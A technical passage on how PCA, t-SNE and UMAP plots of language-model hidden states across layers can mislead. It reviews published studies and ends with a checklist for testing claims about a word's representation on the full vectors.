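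A high share of explained variance can also mislead, because outlier dimensions may account for most of it. In the four vectors for "cell" from the comparison of corrections for anisotropy, position has a variance of 100 and sense has a variance of 3. The first component is therefore position, which accounts for 97% of the variance, and the second is sense. If a second outlier dimension varied independently with a variance of 50, it would replace sense as the second component. A plot of the first two components would then explain 98% of the variance but would not separate the two senses.

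The scales of a plot's axes can also distort distances. In the original example, the gap between positions is 20 units and the gap between senses is 3.5. Plotting software often stretches each axis to fill the frame, which would make the two gaps look equally large. De Bodt and colleagues recommend using the same scale on both axes and printing the share of variance beside each.

Using a single set of PCA axes for all the layers can also show some layers much less faithfully than others. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear and Does Not Descend*, collected hidden states from the 13 levels of Pythia-160M, from the embedding to the last layer. For each word in the vocabulary, Quemy averaged the states at the positions just before it, then scaled every layer's cloud of points to the same size and fitted one PCA to all the layers together. Sixteen components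 captured 82.7% of the pooled variance, but the share varied by layer, from 79% in the middle of the network to 52% at the output and only 12% at layer 0. A plot on such axes would make the points seem to start in a tight bunch and then spread out, even if they were just as spread out at layer 0 in directions the plot omits.

### Smooth arcs from random walks

PCA can also turn a path without any pattern into a smooth curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k explains this share of the variance:

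share of component k = 6 / (π²k²)

When PCA is applied to a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, even though the steps favour no direction. The walk's coordinate on component k at step t of n is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

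The shape appears because positions that are close in time are also close in space. The direction of greatest variance separates the early positions from the late ones, and the next direction separates the middle from both ends. The result looks like a path that turns back halfway, although nothing special happened there.

One token's hidden states might produce the same arc, because the residual stream is a running sum of updates and unrelated vectors in hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Suppose a 12-layer model adds 12 updates of equal length, all at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two states is then proportional to the number of layers between them. The first two principal components of the 13 states explain 61% and 16% of the variance, and the states lie exactly on a parabola when plotted on those components, so a walk of only 12 steps can produce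 the arc.

Applying this result to the residual stream is an inference, because Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a network's weights during training, not hidden states across layers. Real updates also differ from the idealised ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that updates often opposed or reinforced the existing hidden state, which would distort the curve.

Quemy's results show that the layers' steps aren't purely random. On words not used for fitting, a linear map with a constant offset predicted 57% to 91% of the variance in the steps of the averaged states. But the steps don't have to be random to produce the arc. A path that moves one unit along the first coordinate, then one along the second, and so on, is completely predictable and still gives the same parabola. The steps only have to be similar in length and nearly at right angles to each other.

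*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) provides some evidence against a pure random walk. In GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, average curvature was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning and analogy tasks and 0.27 to 0.31 for changes in surface wording. If curvature is read as the angle between successive steps, these paths are much straighter than a random walk in many dimensions, whose steps are nearly at right angles (1.57 radians). The difference between tasks is also hard to explain by an artefact that affects them all.

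The paper reports that its findings hold up against a control with shuffled layers, but this control can't rule out the artefact, because shuffling a random walk's positions would also destroy its smooth curve. A more informative control would keep the layers in order and the updates at their original lengths, but give each update a random direction.

The arc can remain even when the path has a real trend. If every step includes the same drift, the first principal component aligns with the drift and the others still behave as they would for a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw this in the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its weights moved in a consistent direction over long stretches, but the plot was still a parabola, with its ends turned slightly outwards.

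### How t-SNE places points

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that converts distances into probabilities of being neighbours. For hidden states xᵢ and xⱼ, the probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour is:

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k ≠ i

If σᵢ is 1 and a point has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, the exponentials are 0.61 and 0.14 and the probabilities are 82% and 18%. The width σᵢ is different for each point. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ to match it. For n points, it then combines the two directions:

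pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Let yᵢ and yⱼ be the positions of the same points in the plot. Their affinity there is:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l

The algorithm moves the points step by step to make the two sets of affinities as similar as possible, by minimising their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

q falls off much more slowly with distance than the exponential in p, so to match a small p, the algorithm often has to put two points much further apart in the plot than they are in the data. This reduces the crowding that spoils many PCA plots, but it also widens the gaps between groups.

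Cluster sizes aren't reliable either, because σᵢ adapts to the local spacing. If one group of points were ten times as spread out as another, its σᵢ values would be about ten times as large. The affinities within the two groups would then be the same, so the groups could appear equally big. The axes have no meaning, since rotating the plot doesn't change the distances in the formula for q.

A reader also can't rely on which clusters lie next to each other. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far apart. When Coda and colleagues ran t-SNE on their ten equidistant clusters, it placed most of them in a ring around the others, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the middle clusters were intermediate in some way.

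### How UMAP places points

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, build a graph instead, linking each point to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. Let d be the distance to a neighbour and ρᵢ the distance from point i to its closest neighbour. The link has the weight:

w = exp(−(d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

The closest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The algorithm sets σᵢ so that a point's k weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. A link can have different weights, a and b, in its two directions, and the algorithm combines them as a + b − ab. For example, 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.9.

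UMAP then arranges the points in the plane as if they were physical objects. Linked points attract each other in proportion to their weight, and randomly sampled pairs repel. If v is the strength of a link calculated from the distance in the plot, the arrangement should minimise:

Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))]

The first term penalises neighbours that end up far apart, and the second penalises unrelated points that end up close together. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the attraction is stronger than in t-SNE, which makes the clusters more compact. Their density also depends on a setting that limits how tightly points can pack, which McInnes and colleagues regard as essentially aesthetic.

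The table summarises what a reader can take from each kind of plot.

| Feature | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | never longer than the true distance, often much shorter | small distances usually mean neighbours; large ones can't be measured |
| Size of a cluster | its spread in the two plotted directions only | not reliable |
| Gap between clusters | real, but other gaps may be hidden | its width is not reliable |
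| Axes | directions of greatest variance | no meaning |

### Different data, same plot

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that clear clusters in a t-SNE plot are little evidence of strong clusters in the data. Their main argument starts from the formula for the affinities p, where adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each exponential by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the affinities stay the same.

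Suppose the occurrences of "cell" form two groups, one for each sense. The squared distance is 1 between occurrences with the same sense and 3 between occurrences with different senses, so the distances are 1 and 1.73, and the silhouette score is 0.73/1.73 = 0.42. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.15. Occurrences with different senses are then only 1% further apart than those with the same sense. The silhouette score falls to 0.01, but t-SNE produces the same plot in both cases.

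A layer could cause a change like this by adding information about each occurrence's sentence that no other occurrence shares. The effect would be roughly the same as giving every occurrence its own extra coordinate with the value √50, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two occurrences. Two layers could then have identical t-SNE plots even though the senses were far better separated, relative to the other variation, at one layer than at the other.

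Bergam and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any dataset with groups, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible plots at every perplexity. They also built such a dataset from real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were much weaker than those in the original data, but the t-SNE plots of the two datasets were practically indistinguishable.

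Adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the order of the neighbours. The t-SNE plot therefore showed correctly which points were closer, but not how much closer they were. Ignoring a constant shift can be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds about the same amount to every squared distance.

Similarly, UMAP's weights stay the same if every distance grows by the same amount, because ρᵢ grows by that amount too. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, UMAP also drew much the same clusters for the blood cells and their weaker imitation, but placed them differently.

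### Similar data, different plots

The same property makes t-SNE unstable. If two datasets have completely different plots, adding a huge constant to all the squared distances in both leaves the plots unchanged. But the distances within each dataset become almost equal, so the two datasets are nearly identical after rescaling. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two plots t-SNE can produce can come from datasets whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. With 200 points and differences of about 1%, they obtained strikingly different plots.

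They constructed these datasets deliberately, so the theorem doesn't show that a typical plot is arbitrary. But the distances between points in real high-dimensional data are often nearly equal. De Bodt and colleagues found this in their Wikipedia vectors, and it may well also be true of hidden states without dominant outlier dimensions.

Adding a single point can also change a whole t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated clearly. When they added one point at the overall average, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than they are to each other. It therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every point, which reduces the probability t-SNE assigns to the original neighbours. A researcher who adds a word's average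 vector to a t-SNE plot as a reference point could cause the same problem.

Bergam and colleagues found the same effect in vectors from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to act as false neighbours could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot, but adding 1,100 distant outliers did not damage the topic clusters.

### Why extreme outliers disappear

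In t-SNE, each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however far away its neighbours are, so even an outlier has to end up reasonably close to other points. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty band between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1 if their diameter is smaller). They proved that with many points, this value cannot exceed about 3.27 in any finished t-SNE plot, whatever the data. In practice, it seldom exceeded 0.2.

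Suppose one token's hidden state has length 1,000 because of a massive activation, and the others have length 10. That token is then at least 49 times as far from every other token as any two of the others are from each other. The first principal component would point almost directly at it, and a PCA plot would squeeze the others into a small spot. PCA is the better choice for finding such tokens, because a t-SNE plot could place the token among the others without any sign that it was unusual.

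Bergam and colleagues saw the same contrast in a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of which were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records separate from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together.

### What the methods get right

There are also proofs that t-SNE preserves clusters under certain conditions. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that the algorithm's first phase, which temporarily strengthens the attraction between neighbours, recovers well-separated clusters. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that the plot separates the clusters correctly for a broad class of data, including well-separated groups with bell-shaped distributions. They also found theoretical evidence that t-SNE can recover part of the structure when their conditions don't hold.

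These proofs show that clusters strongly separated in the data will be separated in the plot. They are compatible with Bergam and colleagues' theorems, which show that the plot can also separate clusters that are not strongly separated in the data. If the senses of "cell" form two separate clusters in the plot, the next step is to calculate a silhouette score, or another measure of separation, from the full vectors.

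When expected clusters are missing, the plot alone can't show why. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, explain that t-SNE and UMAP first calculate weighted links between neighbouring points, then place the points in the plane. Either step may lose the clusters. They suggest checking the first step by measuring what share of each point's link weight goes to points with the same label. If an occurrence in the prison sense has a total weight of 0.9 to other prison occurrences and 0.3 to biological ones, this share is 0.9/1.2 = 75%. If the share is high for most points but the plot is still mixed, the placement step lost the clusters.

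De Bodt and colleagues defend these plots as tools for exploration, comparing them to microscopes. A plot can reveal things nobody thought to test for, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels or, in a collection of scientific abstracts, clusters of retracted papers. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics, while PCA showed only a blur. Across four datasets, t-SNE preserved the most nearest neighbours, while PCA and a related method best preserved the overall pattern of distances.

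The same comparison shows that t-SNE and UMAP can make continuous variation look like separate groups. In data from cells sampled as brain tissue developed, both methods, especially t-SNE, emphasised separate clusters and hid the gradual development. In genetic data, a person with parents from two continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a gradual shift in a word's representation could look like a jump, and a use of the word halfway between two senses could look like a clear case of one.

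De Bodt and colleagues therefore advise against basing definite claims or further calculations on a two-dimensional plot. A researcher can use a plot to form a hypothesis, for example that a word's occurrences split into groups at layer 6, and then test it on the full hidden states.

### Run-to-run variation and ensembles

PCA gives the same result every time, except that an axis may be flipped. t-SNE and UMAP can produce different arrangements depending on where the points start, and UMAP also samples repelling pairs at random. To compare two plots, researchers shift, rotate and rescale one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measure the remaining mismatch, called the Procrustes distance. By this measure, McInnes and colleagues found UMAP much more stable than t-SNE when they plotted only part of a dataset of a million cells.

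In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The results were much more stable for some datasets than for others. For a set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two people using identical settings could reach different conclusions.

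However, a stable plot can still be wrong. The researchers also plotted points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with no clusters. UMAP produced the same denser and sparser patches in every run. The patches came from random irregularities in the sample, and they recurred because every run used the same points.

They propose combining many runs into one plot, called an ensemble, by aligning the runs and placing each point at its median position. They also add a little random noise to the data before each run, or leave out some points, to expose patterns that depend on chance features of the sample. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on standard measures of plot quality. Larger amounts damaged the fine detail but often improved the overall layout.

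They prefer the median to the mean because, they argue, every median position occurs in at least one run. But a median taken separately for each coordinate may not occur in any run. If a point lands at (0, 0), (1, 5) and (5, 1) in three runs, its median is (1, 1), which is none of those positions. Their alternative, drawing an ellipse around each point to show how far it moves between runs, avoids this problem.

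An ensemble can't correct a distortion that all the runs share. If every run exaggerates the gap between two groups, so will their median.

UMAP needs particular care with small samples. McInnes and colleagues warn that it can find structure in noise and that its approximations may work poorly with fewer than 500 points. Studies of a single word often have far fewer. With ten occurrences of each of two senses, the default of 15 neighbours links every occurrence to at least five with the other sense, so this setting alone could blur a real distinction.

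## How can a plot of one word across layers be checked?

Researchers often show how a word's representation changes with depth by printing a row of two-dimensional plots, one for each layer. Each plot is subject to the distortions that affect any single plot. If the software fits each layer separately, points can also change places from one plot to the next even though the hidden states have kept the same arrangement. Fitting the layers together reduces this problem but has other drawbacks, so a change in the plots still needs a test on the full hidden states.

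### Why clusters seem to move

Suppose the occurrences of "cell" vary mainly in two ways, by sense and by position in the sentence. At layer 5, the variance is 10 for sense and 9 for position, so a PCA plot has sense on its horizontal axis. At layer 6, the variances are 9 and 10, so the axes swap. An occurrence at (3, 1) jumps to about (1, 3), although its hidden state has hardly changed. *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (Vernier, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) reports such reflections in PCA plots of data that change over time, as well as apparent rotations when the main directions of variation shifted.

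Random starting positions alone can move a cluster in a t-SNE or UMAP plot. In one example from Vernier and colleagues, t-SNE kept the local structure of a set of clothing images from one step to the next but put the groups in completely different places. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) calls separate UMAP plots impractical for following change, based on simulated data about developing cells.

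Plots of different layers can also mislead if the software stretches each one to fill its frame. Two senses could be 0.1 apart at layer 1 and 10 apart at layer 8 and still look equally well separated.

### Separate, shared and aligned fits

One remedy is to fit a single projection to the hidden states of all layers. Vernier and colleagues compared shared and separate fits on ten datasets that change over time, including football statistics, sound recordings and the hidden states of an image classifier during training. The stability score in the table is the rank correlation between how far each item moved in the plot at each step and how far it moved in the full space. The neighbour score is the share of an item's nearest neighbours in the full space that are also its nearest neighbours in the plot.

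| Method | Fit | Neighbour score | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | separate | 0.493 | 0.453 |
| PCA | shared | 0.485 | 0.673 |
| t-SNE | separate | 0.573 | 0.002 |
| t-SNE | shared | 0.432 | 0.487 |
| Dynamic t-SNE | joint, with a penalty on movement | 0.408 | 0.192 |
| UMAP | separate | 0.542 | 0.089 |
| UMAP | shared | 0.387 | 0.316 |

When each step had its own t-SNE plot, a point's movement between plots was practically unrelated to how much the data had changed. Fitting all the steps together made t-SNE and UMAP more stable, but the plots kept fewer of each point's neighbours because one arrangement had to suit every step. For PCA, fitting the steps together did almost no harm on average. Dynamic t-SNE was less stable than t-SNE fitted to all the steps together, even though it was designed for stability.

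None of the ten datasets contained the layers of a language model, where a shared PCA can do much worse. Quemy's shared axes captured only 12% of the variance at layer 0. Layers also differ in ways unrelated to a word's senses. If layer 6 adds the same long vector to every occurrence, the first shared component will mostly show depth. Subtracting each layer's mean removes this shift, but also hides any movement of the whole group.

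A shared fit also relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every layer. Suppose the senses of "cell" differ along coordinate 1 at layer 5 and by the same amount along coordinate 3 at layer 6. A shared plot of coordinates 1 and 2 would show the senses merging, although they are still equally far apart. Shared axes are therefore useful for tracking how one occurrence's vector changes across layers. Separate PCA plots can be good enough for checking whether the senses are apart at each layer, as long as nobody interprets the movement between plots.

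The umap-learn guide *How to use AlignedUMAP* describes three ways of lining up UMAP plots. The simplest is to fit each plot separately, then shift, rotate and rescale it to match the previous one. This treats the cloud of points as a whole, as Islam and Fleischer (2022) explain in *Manifold-aligned Neighbor Embedding*, so it can't repair a plot in which two of several clusters have swapped places. The second is to start each plot from the positions in the previous one. The third, Aligned UMAP, arranges all the plots together and limits how far an item can move between them.

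*IRIS* (2026) lists two requirements for Aligned UMAP: a small number of steps, and the same items in several of them. The hidden states of one word meet both, since every occurrence has a vector at every layer. The main drawback is that stronger alignment keeps items in place but makes each plot less faithful to its own data. The method is also slower than a single fit, though not prohibitively. In umap-learn's example, ten overlapping sets of up to 400 handwritten digits took about a minute.

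The alignment strength setting can make a row of plots look misleadingly smooth. In *Diversity of symptom phenotypes in SARS-CoV-2 community infections* (2021), the researchers slowly raised the strength until the plots for different parts of their data looked aligned by eye. This makes the plots easier to compare, but their resemblance is then not evidence that the data are alike. A strongly aligned row of plots for "cell" could likewise suggest gradual development regardless of how the layers changed the word's representation. Repeating the plots at several strengths shows which movements depend on the setting.

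### Warning signs in LayerFlow

LayerFlow, a tool by Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), displays signs of distortion alongside the plots. Earlier tools focused on making embeddings easier to compare. Embedding Comparator put small plots side by side and scored how many nearest neighbours an item kept, while Emblaze used an animated scatterplot. LayerFlow's direct predecessor, LMExplorer, introduced a row of linked plots for studying the self-similarity of words.

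LayerFlow draws one plot per layer with PCA, UMAP or Aligned UMAP, and uses lines to connect the positions of each occurrence of the word from layer to layer. When occurrences stay together, it merges their lines into bands, and it moves clusters vertically to keep the bands from overlapping. Moving the clusters makes the bands easier to follow but, as Sevastjanova and colleagues acknowledge, distorts the distances between clusters, so the vertical gap between two bands isn't a reliable measure of how far apart the clusters are.

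The tool offers several ways to compare a plot with the full hidden states. It can cluster the full vectors and outline those clusters in the plot. If an outline spans several visible groups, either the projection or the clustering is wrong. It can also draw lines from each occurrence to its nearest neighbours in the full space, so that long lines show which neighbours the projection has placed far apart. A distance matrix, which doesn't use the projection, shows the distance between every pair of full vectors as a coloured square, ordered so that groups appear as blocks.

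LayerFlow's clustering could mislead users in two ways. It chooses the clustering rule separately for each layer, by silhouette score, so the number of clusters can change between layers only because the rule changed. It also clusters the points in the plot by cosine distance, which depends on the position of the origin, and the origin of a UMAP plot has no meaning. For example, points at (1, 1) and (5, 5) have a cosine distance of 0. If the whole plot moves 3 units left and 3 down, the points are at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible value.

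### Scoring the neighbours in a plot

Trustworthiness is a common score for how many false neighbours a plot contains. For n points and k neighbours, scikit-learn's *trustworthiness* documentation defines it as:

T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, r(i, j) − k)

Here j runs over the k nearest neighbours of point i in the plot, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbours in the full space. In an example with six occurrences of "cell" and k = 1, four have the correct nearest neighbour in the plot. The fifth is plotted closest to its fourth-nearest neighbour in the full space, which adds a penalty of 3, and the sixth is plotted closest to its third-nearest, which adds 2. The score is 1 − 2/48 × 5 = 0.79. A random arrangement scores about 0.5 when k is small compared with n, so a score has to be well above that to be good evidence that neighbours in the plot are also close in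 the full space.

The companion score, continuity, penalises missing neighbours, which are close in the full space but not in the plot. A plot that splits one group into two tight clusters may have high trustworthiness but lower continuity. Researchers sometimes confuse the two scores. Sevastjanova and colleagues equate trustworthiness with missing neighbours, and Vernier and colleagues describe it using the rank from the plot instead of the full space, which would make the penalty zero for every false neighbour.

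Both scores use only the order of the neighbours. A t-SNE plot can therefore exaggerate a tiny gap between two senses, in the way Bergam and colleagues demonstrated, and still have a perfect score.

LayerFlow adds a false-positive rate (FPR) and a false-negative rate (FNR), which compare the plot with clusters in the full space. Suppose an occurrence p belongs to a cluster of m occurrences. Starting from p, the algorithm repeatedly collects the plotted point that is closest to any point it already has, until it has m − 1 others. Then:

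- FPR = collected points from outside p's cluster / all points outside p's cluster
- FNR = members of p's cluster that it missed / all other members of p's cluster

For example, suppose occurrences A, B and C have the prison sense, D, E and F have the biological sense, and each sense forms a cluster in the full space. The plot wrongly places C among the biological occurrences. Starting from A, the algorithm collects B and then D. It has collected one of the three points outside A's cluster, so the FPR is 33%. It has missed one of the two other points in A's cluster, so the FNR is 50%.

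Collecting points step by step is fairer to elongated clusters than taking the nearest points. Suppose one cluster lies at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and a second lies at −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5. Two of the four points nearest to 0 belong to the second cluster, but the step-by-step algorithm starts at 0 and collects 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The two rates aren't independent, though. The algorithm collects exactly as many points as p's cluster has other members, so it misses one member for each outsider it collects, and the rates differ only in their denominators. Suppose 95 of 100 occurrences form one cluster and the other five are outliers scattered through the plot. If the algorithm starts from a member and collects four of the outliers, the FPR is 4/5 = 80% and the FNR is 4/94 = 4%. A high FPR can therefore result from a few errors when one cluster contains nearly all the occurrences.

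### Four words in BERT

Sevastjanova and colleagues gave a computational linguist a ten-minute introduction to LayerFlow and asked the linguist to explore "strike", "cell" and "post" in BERT. The sentences came from the Groningen Meaning Bank, an annotated collection of 38,405 English sentences.

For "strike", the linguist compared PCA and Aligned UMAP in two middle layers, drawing a line from each occurrence to its nearest neighbour in the full space. In the PCA plots, many lines ran between separate clusters, and some lines within clusters were long. Aligned UMAP showed three distinct clusters, including one for hunger strikes, which mostly matched groups in the full space. The comparison somewhat favours UMAP, because UMAP optimises for keeping neighbours together. Occurrences also switched clusters less often with Aligned UMAP, but the method penalises movement, so this is weak evidence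 that its plot is better.

For "cell", both methods separated mobile phones from the other senses, with PCA doing so along the first principal component. The second component separated biological cells from prison cells in layers 2, 4 and 5, and the phrase "cell block" formed a further group in layers 4 and 5. In the first layers, Aligned UMAP placed the biological, prison and political senses close together, and the clustering step merged them into one cluster, which led to a poor quality score. The linguist saw that the three senses were still separate within this cluster and concluded that the clustering was at fault.

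That explanation is plausible, but the colours it relied on marked word senses assigned by GlossBERT, a sense classifier that is itself a version of BERT. We should therefore expect some agreement between its labels and BERT's hidden states. The groups may also reflect neighbouring words more than senses. BERT can attend to "phone" in "cell phone" and to "block" in "cell block", and the linguist noticed that the PCA groups tended to share such phrases. A silhouette score calculated from the full vectors with human sense labels would show whether the senses were separate, and leaving out the fixed phrases would show how much of the separation depended on them.

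For "post", Aligned UMAP drew distinct clusters in the early layers, although the distance matrices showed that the occurrences were nearly identical there. Clustering the full vectors put almost all of them into one group, with a few outliers. The FPR was high in many places in the first nine layers, but the FNR indicated problems only in layers 6 to 9. The single large cluster could explain this difference, as in the example with 95 occurrences. But clustering wasn't the only problem, because the neighbour lines confirmed that many occurrences were plotted in a different cluster from their nearest neighbour. The linguist also found some of the plotted clusters in the matrices, but judged the distances too small for strong conclusions.

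Sevastjanova and colleagues also used "active" to check whether the tool reproduced the known result that BERT represents syntactic structure in its middle layers. Aligned UMAP separated uses like "active volcano" from uses like "the volcano is active", especially in those layers. Only one or two occurrences were in a different group from their nearest neighbour, and the FPR was low, so the groups seem to exist in the hidden states. They could still reflect the adjacent words rather than syntax, since a noun follows "active" in one group and a verb such as "is" tends to precede it in the other.

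These case studies involved one linguist, one model and four words, with at most about 150 occurrences per layer. Three visualisation experts also gave feedback on the design and liked having several kinds of warning together. Users found the quality scores among the hardest parts to interpret. The study didn't measure whether LayerFlow prevents mistakes. A later study could test this by giving people a mixture of faithful and misleading plots and counting their errors with and without the warnings.

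### Checking other published plots

Voita and colleagues used t-SNE plots of each layer to illustrate their account of how training tasks shape representations. In one row of plots, occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" gradually mix in the left-to-right model and the translation encoder. In the masked model, the blanked-out occurrences form a separate cluster at the first layer and join the appropriate words in later layers. Other rows show "it" coloured by its position in the sentence and "is" coloured by grammatical label.

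Voita and colleagues counted nearest neighbours using the original vectors, so their main claims about word identity, position and grammatical labels don't depend on the plots. They report no such count for the blanked-out occurrences alone, but a separate cluster at the first layer is unsurprising because all the blanks start from the same embedding.

In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) took several precautions when plotting GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. They fitted one PCA to all of a model's layers, scaled every vector to length 1 so that the longer vectors of later layers wouldn't dominate, and left out the first token because its vector is extremely long. The plots showed a clear progression from layer to layer. However, they plotted averages over many passages or positions, which hides how much individual tokens vary. The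 tokens of two neighbouring layers could overlap almost completely even if their averages were clearly apart.

UMAP plots of individual vectors also showed the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward parts in separate regions. This separation appeared in every run, but some LLaMA plots contained a few distant outliers that squeezed everything else together. In one plot, two outliers from different texts lay almost on top of each other. Comparing the original vectors in the full space showed that they pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

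Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, measured distances within PCA plots. They gave Llama 3 8B a question and 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to 11 places in the input. For each layer, they plotted the last token's hidden state for the resulting 11 prompts and calculated the average distance between successive points on the plot. This average rose until about layer 21 and then fell. They interpreted the rise as growing separability.

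The distances alone can't support this interpretation. A PCA plot can preserve a different share of the true distance at each layer. If two points are always 10 apart, but the plot captures 81% of their squared distance at one layer and 36% at another, the plotted distances are 9 and 6. Hidden states also tend to get longer with depth, which increases distances without making the prompts easier to tell apart. There was also only one prompt for each place, so the plot can't show how much prompts with the same place differ. A gap of 5 between two places is large if prompts with the same place differ by 1, but not if they differ by 20.

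Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in UMAP plots of the 11 points, but UMAP's default setting of 15 neighbours would link every point to all the others. A better test would divide the distances between places by the variation within each place, using the full vectors. They already had the data for this, because they had trained their probes on 10,000 prompts for each place. Those probes used the full hidden states, so the main finding, that the model often encodes where the answer is even when it answers wrongly, doesn't depend on the plots.

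Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked a plot more thoroughly in *The Shape of Addition*. They plotted last-layer hidden states from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as it added three large numbers. UMAP grouped the states by the digit the model was about to write, and within each digit by the amount carried over from the column to the right. t-SNE showed the same two levels of grouping. Trustworthiness with 50 neighbours was 0.995 for UMAP, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.863 for PCA. They then measured cosine distances in all 2,560 dimensions, and these followed the carry as the plot suggested.

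The first two principal components held only 18% of the variance, so PCA's failure to show the finer groups doesn't imply that the structure is nonlinear, though they take it as a sign that it is. Two axes can miss most of the differences between ten groups even if the structure is entirely linear, as in Coda and colleagues' PCA plot of ten equidistant clusters.

### A checklist for one word

1. State the claim in measurable terms before interpreting the plots, for example that the prison and biological occurrences of "cell" are further apart, relative to the variation within each sense, at layer 6 than at layer 2.
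2. Take the vectors from the same point in every layer, before any final normalisation, and set aside tokens with massive activations.
3. Calculate the average distance between occurrences at each layer and print it beside the plot. If the occurrences are almost identical, as those of "post" were in BERT's early layers, any clusters in the plot are magnified small differences.
4. Make one row of plots with a shared PCA, giving the share of variance captured at each layer, and another with Aligned UMAP at several alignment strengths.
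5. Repeat the UMAP plots with different random starts and numbers of neighbours, and disregard clusters that come and go.
6. Calculate trustworthiness and continuity for every layer, and draw neighbour lines for the occurrences that the claim depends on.
7. If the claim is about movement, compare how far each occurrence moves in the plots with how far its full vector moves.
8. Test the claim on the original vectors, using occurrences that played no part in suggesting it. With sense labels, calculate the silhouette score at each layer, then shuffle the labels 999 times and recalculate it. If only nine of the shuffled scores are as high as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. To test for a change between layers, compare the difference between their real scores with the differences from the shuffled labels, using the same shuffle at both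 layers. Repeat the test with a single-sense word from the same texts, labelled by topic, to see how much separation topic alone can produce.

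## When does a change across layers show that information has moved?

Every occurrence of "cell" starts from the same embedding, so a difference between the vectors of two occurrences at layer 6 is evidence that information has moved, unless the difference comes only from their positions. The difference doesn't show at which layer the information arrived, which token it came from or whether the model uses it. A change in one occurrence's vector from layer to layer is weaker evidence, because a layer can change a vector without adding information from other tokens.

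### What a changed vector leaves open

Take the two-token texts "prison cell" and "blood cell", which a decoder might continue with "door" and "count".

A vector can change a lot without any information moving between tokens. Suppose the hidden state at "cell" is (1, 0) whether the word follows "prison" or "blood", and the feed-forward part of the next layer adds (0, 3). The old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.32, but the addition is the same in both texts, so none of it came from the first token.

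Conversely, a small change can carry the information that determines the next word. Suppose the state at "cell" is (10, 0), and attention adds (0, 0.1) after "prison" and (0, −0.1) after "blood". Each new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.99995 to the old one. If later layers multiply the second number by 100, the states become (10, 10) and (10, −10), which differ enough for the model to predict "door" in one text and "count" in the other. A plot of the two states would show them separating in the later layers, although attention added the information earlier.

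A property can also be readable from the state even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a third number in the state is 1 after "prison" and −1 after "blood", but every later weight applied to it is zero. A probe could identify the first token perfectly from this number, but flipping its sign would not change the model's predictions.

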